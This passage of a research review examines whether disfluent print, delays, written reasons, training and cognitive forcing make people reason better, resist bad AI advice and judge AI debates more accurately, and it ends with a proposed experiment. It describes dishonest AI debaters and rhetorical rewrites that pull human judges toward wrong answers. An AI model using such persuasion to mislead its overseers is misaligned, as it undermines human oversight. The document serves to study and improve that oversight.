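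The result is nevertheless the most interesting in this group for anyone who wants fairer judges, because it concerns reading arguments rather than puzzles. It has received far less scrutiny than the CRT experiment. A useful replication would give people a case with a known answer and vary whether their first impression was right. Researchers could then count how many people were led away from the right answer as well as how many were led towards it.

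### Memory for hard-to-read text

Someone following a long argument also has to remember it, because a reply makes little sense if they have forgotten the claim it answers. The case for hard-to-read print once looked better for memory than for reasoning. The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make learning feel harder but help people remember, such as testing themselves instead of rereading. A hard-to-read font might be another such difficulty.

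Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan (2011), in *Fortune favors the bold (and the italicized)*, tested how hard-to-read type affects learning, first in a laboratory and then in a school. In the laboratory, 28 people had 90 seconds to learn the features of three imaginary species of aliens. After 15 minutes of other tasks, those who had read the list in small grey type remembered 87 percent of the features they were asked about, compared with 73 percent for those who had read it in larger black type. The researchers then changed the fonts on worksheets and slides at a high school in Ohio. Among the 222 students, those with the hard-to-read materials did better on their normal tests (effect size *d* = 0.45).

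The school experiment is more impressive than most in this field because it used real lessons and real tests. But whole classes received one font or the other, and all the students in a class might do better because it was livelier that month or met at a better time of day. An analysis that treats the 222 students as independent results will then overstate how strong the evidence is.

In their 2015 pooled study, Meyer and colleagues still thought that hard-to-read fonts might help memory. They cited six papers that reported a benefit and two that did not, and suggested that reading words more slowly could help people remember them without helping them reason. Their count makes the evidence look more uniform than it was. One of the six was a poster at a university event, another used upside-down words, and a third combined unusual fonts with deliberate mistakes in the study material. Bjork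 co-wrote one of the two papers that reported no benefit.

Later studies went against the idea. In 2016 alone, several groups found that harder print did not improve recall. Xie, Zhou and Liu (2018) then combined 39 experiments with 3,135 participants in *Null effects of perceptual disfluency on learning outcomes in a text-based educational context*. They found that harder print had no effect on how much people remembered or how well they applied what they had learned to new problems. With that many participants, an average benefit close to the one in the Ohio school would have shown up clearly.

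The meta-analysis also found that people spent longer on hard-to-read material and expected to remember less of it. As with the CRT, the extra time did not improve their performance.

Disfluent text could help some learners even if its average effect is zero. One suggestion was that it helps only people with a large working memory, who can cope with the print and still have capacity left for the content. A preregistered replication of the experiment behind this suggestion, with 96 people, found no benefit at any level of working memory. A sample of that size could easily miss a modest difference between learners, but the original claim now has little support. More recently, Beege and Mengelkamp found that an illegible font helped with material whose parts people could learn separately. That finding would matter less to someone judging an argument, because the parts of an argument depend on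 one another.

#### Sans Forgetica

In 2018, designers and psychologists at RMIT University in Melbourne released Sans Forgetica, a typeface meant to improve memory. Its letters lean backwards and have gaps that the reader has to fill in. It offered a good test of the theory because its makers had tried to choose the right amount of difficulty, rather than using an arbitrary hard-to-read font.

Taylor, Sanson and colleagues (2020), in *Disfluent difficulties are not desirable difficulties*, compared Sans Forgetica with Arial in four experiments with 882 people. People found Sans Forgetica harder to read. In the second experiment, those who studied pairs of words in Sans Forgetica remembered fewer of them. The last two experiments used longer passages of information, and the font made almost no difference to what people recalled. The science news site Refractor quoted Kimberley Wade, one of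 the researchers, as saying that the font is novel and hard to read but that "its effects might well end there".

Geller, Davis and Peterson (2020) reached the same conclusion in *Sans Forgetica is not desirable for learning*, and their experiments also compared the font with methods that do improve memory. In one, people studied pairs of words in which the second word was either in Sans Forgetica or had letters missing. Supplying the missing letters improved their memory, but reading the font did not. In another, people read a passage about groundwater and remembered more from sentences that the researchers had highlighted than from plain ones. They remembered sentences in Sans Forgetica no better than plain ones.

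## Delays, required reasons and other ways to make people check

Unlike Sans Forgetica, the methods that improved memory gave people something specific to do or look at. The same may be true of methods for improving reasoning. Instead of changing the font, an experimenter can make people wait before answering, ask for their reasons, or warn them about likely mistakes.

Delays, required reasons and training act on different steps between a first answer and a better one. A forced wait makes people take longer, but they may not use the time to think. Having to write down their reasons makes people go back over their answer, though perhaps only to defend it. Training tries to help people notice that their first answer could be wrong, which is what Alter and colleagues hoped faint print would do.

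### Waiting, giving reasons and training

In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) compared many of these measures in one experiment. They registered their predictions in advance and randomly assigned 3,667 UK adults to 18 conditions, with at least 200 people in each. Everyone answered the same five multiple-choice problems online, in random order. Three came from the CRT. The fourth asked whether roses must be living things if all living things need water and roses need water. It doesn't follow that they must. The fifth described Claire, a bright former student activist, and asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first is more likely because it includes the second.

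The average scores below come from the published distributions, and *d* compares each group with the 407 people in two control groups. The times cover only the test, not the training.

| Measure | Average score out of 5 | *d* | Median time on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | | 93 seconds |
| Limit of 5 seconds per problem | 1.5 | −0.46 | 37 seconds |
| Limit of 10 seconds per problem | 1.6 | −0.38 | 44 seconds |
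| Wait of at least 10 seconds per problem | 2.2 | −0.01 | 100 seconds |
| Wait of at least 20 seconds per problem | 2.3 | 0.02 | 139 seconds |
| Written reasons for each answer | 2.5 | 0.19 | 389 seconds |
| Payment of 20 pence per correct answer | 2.5 | 0.18 | 105 seconds |
| Short training | 2.7 | 0.31 | 113 seconds |
| Long training | 3.2 | 0.58 | 127 seconds |

People in the waiting conditions could not submit an answer until the time was up, and an on-screen message told them to consider it carefully. Neither wait raised scores. The 10-second wait was a weak test, because people in the control group already took about 19 seconds per problem. The 20-second wait lengthened the typical response to 28 seconds, a much bigger change than the one second per problem that hard-to-read print adds. A small benefit is still possible, since the approximate 95 percent interval for *d* runs from −0.15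 to 0.19.

Time limits made people do worse, even though most people given five seconds took longer than that. Many other studies compare a rushed group with a delayed one and have no group that works at its own pace. The delayed group will usually do better in such a study, but only because the other group had to hurry.

Having to write at least a sentence of explanation helped people a little, but they took four times as long. It was also the only measure that reduced wrong answers other than the lure, perhaps because people caught arithmetic slips when they wrote out their work. Isler and Yilmaz found a larger benefit (*d* = 0.47) in an earlier experiment, but they cite studies in which asking for reasons did nothing or made decisions worse. Paying people for correct answers helped about as much as asking for reasons and added only 12 seconds.

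It may matter whether people give their reasons before or after they settle on an answer. In another condition, people first answered each problem within five seconds. They then saw their answer again, waited at least 10 seconds and explained their final choice. They improved on their rushed answers, but only to the control group's average of 2.2, whereas people who explained their answers without being rushed first averaged 2.5. That difference has a *p*-value of about 0.05, calculated from the published scores, so it may be due to chance. We would also expect it if some people used the explanation to defend their first answer, which Pennycook and colleagues call rationalisation.

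#### What the training taught

The training consisted of three questions with tempting wrong answers, one of them about Moses and the Ark. People in the short version learned the correct answers. People in the long version also read why the tempting answers were wrong and wrote four sentences about what they had learned. During the test, both groups saw a reminder to pause and reconsider their initial answer.

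The long training had three times the effect of written reasons. Over five problems, it lengthened the median session by about 340 seconds, compared with about 300 for written reasons. The training only has to be done once, whereas written reasons take extra time on every problem. However, the participants took the test immediately after the training, so it is unclear how long the benefit would last.

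A more serious doubt is that people may have improved by learning to distrust whatever came to mind first, since the obvious answer to every problem on this test was wrong. That habit would hurt them on questions whose obvious answer is right, such as Song and Schwarz's question about Switzerland, but the test included none. Isler and Yilmaz also say that the training may have worked well because it resembled the test.

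Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals learned about common reasoning errors and then diagnosed bipolar disorder in children more accurately from written cases designed to provoke those errors. In another study in the review, similar training did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. *Reflection predicts and leads to decreased conspiracy belief* (2025) reports that training against reasoning errors lowered belief in conspiracy theories, including theories about COVID-19. Judging conspiracy theories is very different from solving arithmetic puzzles, but unless people also judged some true claims, the fall in belief could again reflect general doubt.

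In one of Isler and Yilmaz's conditions, people read that many people believe reason leads to good decisions, and that they should rely on it instead of emotion. They scored about the same as the control group (*d* = 0.01) but reported relying on reason much more (*d* = 0.93), so people's own reports of careful thinking are not a safe way to tell whether a measure has worked. Sirota and colleagues' instruction to pay attention and reflect did help with verbal riddles, so the wording or the type of problem may make a difference.

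### Deciding before seeing the advice

An AI system's advice can itself be the tempting wrong answer, and following it when it is wrong is called overreliance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine its content, although many designers hoped explanations would help people spot bad advice.

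They tested an alternative called cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgment at the moment of decision. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors may use a checklist or pause before making a diagnosis. In their experiment, 199 Mechanical Turk workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system advised them. On a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and wrongly suggested replacing something else.

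Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs. In the first, people made their own choice, then saw the advice and could change their minds. In the second, they saw a message that the AI was processing the image and waited 30 seconds for the advice. In the third, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI advice | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
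|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people resist bad advice, but when the advice was bad they still did much worse than people who had no advice. Forcing also made almost no difference to overall accuracy, which fits with the improvement on bad advice only if people did worse with forcing when the AI was right. The published averages imply that, when the AI was right, about 72 percent of people picked the right ingredient if they saw the advice immediately, compared with about 67 percent with forcing. That five-point loss is within the margin of error, but if it is real, forcing would reduce overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 80 percent of the time.

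Buçinca and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that a 30-second wait works as well as answering first. They found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, which seems to contradict Isler and Yilmaz's results. But only about 45 people used each design, and each person saw just three pieces of wrong advice, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

The two waits also came at different points. Isler and Yilmaz's participants could already see the problem and the possible answers, and the tempting answer had probably occurred to them within a few seconds. Buçinca and colleagues' participants could study the meal for half a minute before the AI suggested anything. Buçinca and colleagues thought people would use that time to form their own answer, then check the advice against it. If they are right, the order of events matters more than the delay, and the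 same 30 seconds after the advice might have done nothing. An experiment could test this by making one group wait before the advice and another wait equally long after it.

Forcing may be unpopular, but the evidence is weaker than Buçinca and colleagues suggest in their summary. They say that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, though, people found forcing more complex than immediate advice but did not like it significantly less or find it more mentally demanding. The study showed more clearly that individuals who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its design by user ratings could easily pick the one that leads to the most overreliance.

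The researchers also compared people by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent among people high in this trait, and from 3 to 6 percent among people low in it. But both groups improved by about 20 points at picking the right ingredient, so the difference between them may be limited to the harder task of choosing a replacement.

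Forcing people to check has not always helped. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in conversations with AI systems, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among people low in need for cognition. Judging the risk of violence is harder than finding the potatoes on a plate, and people who cannot form a good opinion unaided gain little from having to form one first.

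### Slow and paced AI output

A simpler way to add a delay is to slow down the AI system. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, proposed this for important decisions such as parole. They argued that speed, which people want in a word processor, may be the wrong goal when someone has to decide whether an algorithm's advice is sound. Their online experiments suggested that people judged an algorithm's accuracy better when it responded slowly.

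Later research raises the problem that people also treat the delay as information about the answer, and what they infer depends on the task. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić et al., 2020) reports that people think prediction is hard for humans and easy for algorithms, so they take a slow human prediction as a sign of care but trust a slow algorithm less.

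With chatbots, a delay can have the opposite effect and make replies seem better than they are. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, asked 240 people to write something or give advice with the help of an AI assistant. The first word of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The same model wrote the replies in every group, so the longer delays did not improve them, but people who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Many of those who waited longer thought the system was deliberating, although some became frustrated or began to doubt its reliability.

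The wait didn't change how people used the assistant, including how often they sent new requests or copied its text. Tan and colleagues did not measure whether anyone caught more mistakes, so people may have checked the slower replies more carefully without it showing in the logs. But a delay that makes a reply seem better thought out gives people a reason to check it less.

#### The same words, shown at once or gradually

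The largest study of paced display took place on compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models side by side and vote for the better one. From March 2026, when a model had already answered the same opening question, the site sometimes chose at random between generating a new answer and reusing an old one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, while reused ones appeared in a fraction of a second.

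Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, used this random choice to compare the two kinds of display. Among answers to the same question, an instant answer was 25.8 percentage points less likely to win a vote that was not a tie. The 265 texts that had been shown both ways won 57 percent of these votes when they appeared gradually and 29 percent when they appeared all at once. Voters also called the instant version less complete, and more often called it superficial or incorrect.

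Because the text was identical in both displays, the results show that many people's verdicts depended on something unrelated to the content, even when they explained those verdicts in terms of the content. The study had no measure of which answers were right, so we can't tell which display led to better votes.

Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may value work more when they can watch it being done. In earlier experiments, users of a simulated travel site valued the same results more after seeing the site search for them. Or text that appears gradually may be easier to follow, while people skim a block that arrives all at once. If the first explanation is right, pacing the text only makes an answer seem better. If the second is right, it could help people understand the answer and perhaps find its mistakes.

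Other experiments that Chen and colleagues describe don't settle this. People accepted AI replies more readily when the text appeared word by word rather than line by line, because they felt more immersed. In another experiment, people rated text highest when it appeared slightly faster than they normally read, though the effect was small. Both experiments measured what people thought of the text, and immersed readers may be less critical.

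Chen and colleagues studied 324,029 conversations in which congestion on the providers' servers delayed some answers for reasons unrelated to their content. Answers that took longer than usual for their length did not win more votes, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points for a doubling of the wait. Doubling the wait made visitors 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question. Data from more than four million ChatGPT replies also suggested that people were less likely to continue after a slow reply. Follow-up questions are one way to check an answer, so a delay meant to encourage scrutiny could discourage some of it.

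### Asking people about particular steps

A designer can ask people about the parts of an answer that might be wrong, instead of slowing them down. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried this with longer and more open-ended work than a multiple-choice question. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI system's plan and a draft based on it. They planted an error in three of the five. People then said whether the work was ready to use and what needed fixing.

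Before giving that feedback, one group picked out the assumptions behind each step of the plan from a list that also contained a false one. A second group considered how the result would differ if a key step changed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

People who looked for assumptions were the most accurate, and those who considered a changed step were the least accurate. These two groups differed by a statistically significant amount, both in accuracy and in how often they accepted flawed work, but neither differed significantly from people who did no exercise. The assumptions group also rejected sound work least often, although that difference could be due to chance. The exercises did not noticeably increase the overall mental effort people reported, and people thought the less effective exercise was more helpful.

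The paper also has an unexplained contradiction. A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, reverses the order of the groups. In this analysis, looking for assumptions more than halves the odds of accurate feedback compared with no exercise (*p* = 0.002). The results for the tasks reverse too, with people less accurate on the flawed drafts in the raw results but more accurate on them in the adjusted ones. The simplest explanation is that the second analysis counted mistakes where it should have counted correct answers. If so, it is evidence that looking for assumptions works. Until the researchers resolve the contradiction, the study gives little support to either exercise.

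*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most earlier research on overreliance used multiple-choice decisions with one right answer. Ghosh and colleagues' experiment is useful despite this problem, because few others have asked people to find an error in a long text.

#### When checking is easier than solving

Guidance may work better when it makes an answer easier to check. In five studies with 731 people, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022, as reported by *AI Watchdog*). For example, people can quickly check the bat-and-ball answer if they see that 5 cents and $1.05 add up to $1.10 and differ by exactly a dollar. They have little reason to check a long explanation if doing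 so takes as much work as solving the original problem.

This also counts against withholding information just to make people think. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which a partial AI solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but a complete solution worked better because it gave people more to check. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes a related criticism of cognitive forcing. Even when the system holds back its recommendation, the information it offers usually supports only that recommendation. Someone who suspects another answer is better gets no help comparing the two.

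Some designs point to relevant facts and leave the conclusion to the person. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI system recommended a response, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. Flagging avoided the bias without adding a delay, but flags that people feel free to disregard might also help less when the system is right.

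Highlights can also make readers check a text. Tan and colleagues describe a study that used colour to mark contested claims, omissions and the system's level of confidence. The colours slowed readers enough to encourage a critical look, but people skimmed when there were too few and found the text a burden when there were too many. Highlighting doubtful words would suit the transcription tool in the 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article better than a hard-to-read font, because it would direct the reader to the most likely mistakes and leave every word legible.

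#### Added time and directed checking

The evidence partly supports a distinction between measures that only add time and measures that direct people to a possible mistake. The clearest contrast is in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, where people given even the short training scored nearly half a problem higher on average than people given the 20-second wait (*p* = 0.005, calculated from the published scores), although those who had to wait spent longer on the test. People who wrote reasons also scored higher than those who had to wait, but the evidence for that difference is weaker (*p* of about 0.12 by the same calculation).

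But the distinction doesn't explain everything. Small payments for correct answers helped about as much as written reasons, even though people who were paid got no advice about where to look. Some people evidently knew how to check and needed only an incentive. Conversely, asking people to consider a changed step gave them something definite to examine, but in the raw results they were no better at finding errors than people who did no exercise.

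The useful measures seem to have made people more likely to compare the tempting answer with something else, such as their own earlier choice, a known type of mistake or a claim they could verify. Time alone may be enough if people get it before the advice and can work out an answer themselves. Otherwise, someone has to know in advance what kind of mistake to warn people about, which is easy for an experimenter who planted the errors but much harder when the advice is about a question nobody has answered yet.

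## Roughened or slowed debate transcripts for human judges

No published experiment appears to have compared judges who read the same debate in clear and hard-to-read print, or judges who were and weren't made to slow down. Any estimate of what these measures would do has to rely on related evidence about how often human judges go wrong, and why.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came closest, by putting a timer on each turn of a debate. Judges had to open the turns in order, wait for a countdown and mark each turn as read before they could open the next. All the judges had the same timer, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. The countdown was also set for a reading speed of 600 words a minute, well above the normal maximum of about 400, so it did little more than stop people from clicking straight through.

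### How well people judge debates

Most of these experiments use hard reading-comprehension questions. The debaters have read a long text and the judge hasn't, which stands in for the gap in knowledge between an AI system and its overseer.

In an early study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed people one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not improve accuracy, though passages that a person had picked out of the text did. The same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

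Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates between skilled debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. They asked about science-fiction stories, choosing questions that most people get wrong after 45 seconds with the story but get right with unlimited time. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software confirmed were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Judges picked the right answer in 84 percent of 154 debates.

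The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 74 percent of consultancy sessions (*p* = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the researchers detected no difference between debate and consultancy.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) selected the AI debaters' most persuasive arguments and found that human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Judges were right 88 percent of the time with a debate, 78 percent with consultancy and 60 percent with only the question and the two possible answers. Letting judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

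Those judges don't seem to have been in a hurry. A transcript had at most 900 words, which takes a little under four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Across the whole project, the judges spent more than 1,000 hours making 6,476 judgments, or at least nine minutes per judgment. That average overstates the time they spent on a fixed transcript because it includes sessions in which they wrote questions. They were also an unusually careful group, since the researchers had kept only 21 of 30 recruits, choosing those who gave good explanations and tended to agree with the others.

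More recent studies have used material other than stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, on which many already had firm opinions. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before a debate to 57.6 percent after it (*p* = 0.028), which still left them wrong more than 40 percent of the time.

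Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because few people would choose an adviser who is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a stronger one, in which people consulted a capable model that could argue for whichever answer it chose. Neither of the paper's two studies found an overall advantage from giving judges extra help. A debate protocol might therefore outperform a deliberately unreliable adviser but not an ordinary chatbot.

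Liu and colleagues' judges did worst of all, scoring little better than chance overall. Each of the 369 judges read one debate about a detective story, without seeing the story itself, and decided which of two suspects was guilty. They were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The researchers describe the gap as an effect of speaking order. But that side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the stories in which it spoke first may have been easier.

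### Why judges go wrong

Michael et al. and Khan et al. both reviewed the debates their judges got wrong and labelled each mistake with one or more causes. The percentages they report are consistent with 24 mistakes in the first study and 57 in the second.

| Cause of a wrong verdict | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge missed or misread something important | 38% | 25% |
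| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | (three rounds fixed) |
| Judge stopped straight after switching sides | 8% | (three rounds fixed) |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Honest debater used the evidence badly | 46% | 67% |
| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Debate was hard to follow | 4% | 9% |
| Right answer was only implicit in the story | 4% | 14% |

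Slower or more careful reading could plausibly fix mistakes of the first kind, but it can't do much about the most common kind, where the honest debater never quotes the sentence that settles the question. The judge won't find that sentence by rereading the transcript. Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters, not the judges, limited accuracy.

A lack of expertise has the same effect as a missing quotation. A judge who knows no chemistry may read both sides of a dispute about a reaction slowly and attentively and still be unable to tell which is right. These experiments mostly avoid that problem, because anyone can follow a short story once they see the relevant lines. Haste may cause a smaller share of mistakes in the scientific disputes that debate is supposed to help with.

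A delay wouldn't help a judge who stops too early. After one round, the judge hasn't seen either side answer the other, and looking at that round for another minute won't change that. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for one more round after the first round and after a change of mind, though they didn't test this. Their scoring rule may have encouraged early stopping, since it subtracted a small penalty from the judge's score for every extra round.

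False intuitions are harder to classify. Someone whose first answer to the bat-and-ball problem is 10 cents has everything they need to correct it, so checking would help. But a judge with a false hunch about a story they haven't read may have nothing to check it against.

Liu and colleagues studied another source of error, the style of an argument. They rewrote one side of each debate to be longer, use more jargon, contain a logical fallacy or keep returning to its opening point. Across the four techniques, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2), although no single technique had a significant effect. They had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way, so rhetoric not selected this way might have less influence.

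It is unclear whether more careful reading would protect people from these techniques. Judges who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for other judges. Noticing the trick may have helped them resist it, or people who already disagreed with a side may have been more inclined to call it biased.

Similarly, judges who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for judges who gave other explanations. In one of the mysteries, the thief is a guest whose pointed heels could have left dents in a bedroom carpet. A judge who noticed that clue would both mention physical evidence and accuse the right person. The difference in accuracy therefore doesn't show that telling people to look for physical evidence would help, but the idea is reasonable to test.

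Adding judges may correct some mistakes that rereading would not. When Khan and colleagues combined the verdicts of up to six people on the same question, giving more weight to confident verdicts, accuracy rose from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. Each judge had read a different transcript, so the improvement may come from averaging out the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges'. The improvement is far larger than any found from changing the font, though using more judges costs several times as much per question.

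### Corrected verdicts and spoiled ones

A measure that makes judges more careful will correct some wrong verdicts and probably spoil some right ones. Suppose that judges get a share *e* of their verdicts wrong, and that haste causes a share *h* of those mistakes. The measure leads a hasty judge to check with probability *t*, and the check puts the verdict right with probability *c*. Meanwhile, the measure spoils a share *m* of the verdicts that would have been right, because some judges misread a word, get tired or talk themselves out of a good answer. Then

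change in accuracy = *e* × *h* × *t* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *m*.

The table applies this to 1,000 verdicts, using two sets of invented numbers. In both sets, *e* is 0.25, *h* is 0.4, *c* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.01. They differ only in *t*, the share of hasty judges the measure causes to check, which is 0.1 for the weak measure and 0.6 for the strong one.

| Out of 1,000 verdicts | Weak measure | Strong measure |
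|---|---|---|
| Wrong without the measure | 250 | 250 |
| Wrong because of haste | 100 | 100 |
| Hasty mistakes that the judge checks | 10 | 60 |
| Mistakes corrected | 5 | 30 |
| Right verdicts spoiled | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Change in accuracy | −0.25 points | +2.25 points |

The weak measure does more harm than good even though it spoils only one right verdict in 100. Right verdicts are three times as common as wrong ones, and any of them can be spoiled, whereas a wrong one is corrected only if three further steps succeed. To break even, the measure could spoil at most one right verdict in 150.

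Under the formula, the most that any measure against haste could add to accuracy is *e* × *h*, and only if it worked every time and spoiled no right verdicts. In Khan and colleagues' debates, 12 percent of verdicts were wrong and a quarter of those involved inattention, so such a measure would raise accuracy by about 3 points. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the gain would be about 6 points, or at most 11 if the measure also prevented every case of stopping too soon. As debaters and judges improve, *e* falls, so there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right verdicts to spoil.

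The pooled CRT data give a rough idea of the net effect of hard-to-read print. At the favourable end of the 95 percent interval, the print prevented about 3 percent of people's mistakes (0.05 out of an average of 1.57), after allowing for any right answers it spoiled. If the same proportion held for a debate judge who is wrong a quarter of the time, accuracy would rise by at most about 0.8 percentage points, and the best single estimate would be roughly zero. Judging a debate is a very different task, but a hard-to-read font wouldn't obviously help more there than on the CRT, where the tempting wrong answers are easy to check.

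Isler and Yilmaz's results are hardly more encouraging about a delay before the verdict. Their results for training, and to a lesser extent for written reasons, suggest that *t* can be higher when people have something specific to do. They don't provide evidence about *m*, because participants had few right first answers to spoil.

The formula is simplified in that it assumes the measure corrects only hasty mistakes and treats all judges and questions alike. A hard-to-read font might help judges who skim but hurt those who already read closely, and the overall change would then depend on who was judging.

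### When doubt about both sides cancels

Hard-to-read print may also make judges more doubtful without making them more careful. But a debate judge can't simply accept fewer claims, because rejecting one answer means choosing the other.

If faint print makes a judge doubt both cases equally, it won't change the verdict. Suppose a judge would give the case for answer A 7 points out of 10 and the case for answer B 6. If faint print lowers each score by 2 points, the scores become 5 and 4, and the judge still picks A.

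But the print may not affect both sides equally. Suppose it takes off a point for every 100 words, because longer arguments mean more hard-to-read text. If A needs 300 words and B only 100, the scores become 4 and 5, and the judge switches to B. This is a problem when the truth takes longer to explain. In the bat-and-ball problem, one subtraction seems to justify 10 cents, but an opponent has to show both that 10 cents is wrong and that 5 cents works.

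Experiments that give both sides equal space would hide this effect. Khan and colleagues limited each argument to 150 words, and Michael and colleagues limited each turn to 750 characters. Liu and colleagues let one side write more in some debates, and in clear print the longer side gained 11.1 points (95 percent interval −0.8 to 22.3). If hard-to-read print made long arguments tiresome, it might remove that advantage, which would help judges when the longer side was wrong but hurt them when it was right.

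Of the 16 judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations, which the screen showed in green if genuine and yellow if unverified. The debater with the right answer will usually have better lines to quote, so making quotations harder to read, or their colours harder to distinguish, could also hurt the honest debater more.

A faint transcript also doesn't change the judge's prior opinion, so a judge who comes to trust both debaters less may fall back on it. On a subject such as COVID-19, where debate seems to help by moving people away from mistaken beliefs, that could undo part of the benefit.

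Finally, difficulty might make the two sides harder to tell apart instead of lowering both scores. If the true side seems better by 0.67 standard deviations on average, a judge will be right 75 percent of the time. If poor print shrinks that gap by a quarter, accuracy falls to 69 percent, even though both sides are equally hard to read.

Even doubt that cancels out perfectly creates more work if overseers use only confident verdicts. Khan and colleagues found that discarding verdicts with less than 75 percent confidence left 65 percent of the questions, and the verdicts on 94 percent of those were right. If judges became less confident in everything, fewer verdicts would reach 75 percent, and someone would have to judge the remaining questions again.

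### Tired judges and readers with poor sight or dyslexia

The CRT takes about a minute, while an overseer might read debates all day. If hard-to-read print slowed reading by 15 percent, a 900-word transcript would take an extra 34 seconds, and 100 of them would take almost an extra hour. Judges might respond by skimming, which roughening is supposed to prevent.

Any benefit would probably fade after a few transcripts as judges got used to the font, but the extra reading effort would remain. An experiment in which each person reads only one debate would therefore test roughening under the most favorable conditions.

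Readers with poor sight or dyslexia could lose much more. Print that most people find mildly annoying may be illegible to someone who struggles with small or faint letters. Suppose 5 percent of judges can no longer follow the transcript, and their accuracy falls from 75 percent to the 50 percent they would get by guessing. Overall accuracy would drop by 1.25 points, which is more than the largest gain the CRT data suggest. An overseer could let these judges enlarge the text or increase the contrast, but that would remove the roughening. Excluding them might turn away excellent judges of an argument.

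Slowing a transcript is easier to make fair than roughening it. A minimum time per turn doesn't affect people who already take longer than that, and they can reread earlier turns if those stay on the screen. The risk is a display that advances automatically, because a pace that slows fast readers may still be too fast for slow ones.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A good test would use debates with known answers and randomly assign judges to one of five versions, all with the same words.

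| Version | What the judge sees | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The whole transcript in ordinary print, with no time limit | The baseline |
| Roughened | The same transcript in small, grey italics | Whether difficulty improves judgment |
| Paced | Clear print, one turn at a time, with a minimum time for each | Whether judges gain from thinking about one side before reading the reply |
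| Delayed | The whole transcript in clear print, with the verdict button locked for as long as the paced version takes | Whether extra time is enough |
| Prompted | Clear print, then a request to check one named claim against the quotations | Whether judges need to know where to look |

The paced and delayed versions need the same minimum time, so that any difference between them comes from when judges have to wait. An experimenter who knows the answer could give it away by always naming a claim from the dishonest side in the prompt. One solution is to choose the side at random and then pick the claim by a fixed rule, such as the first one that the other side disputes.

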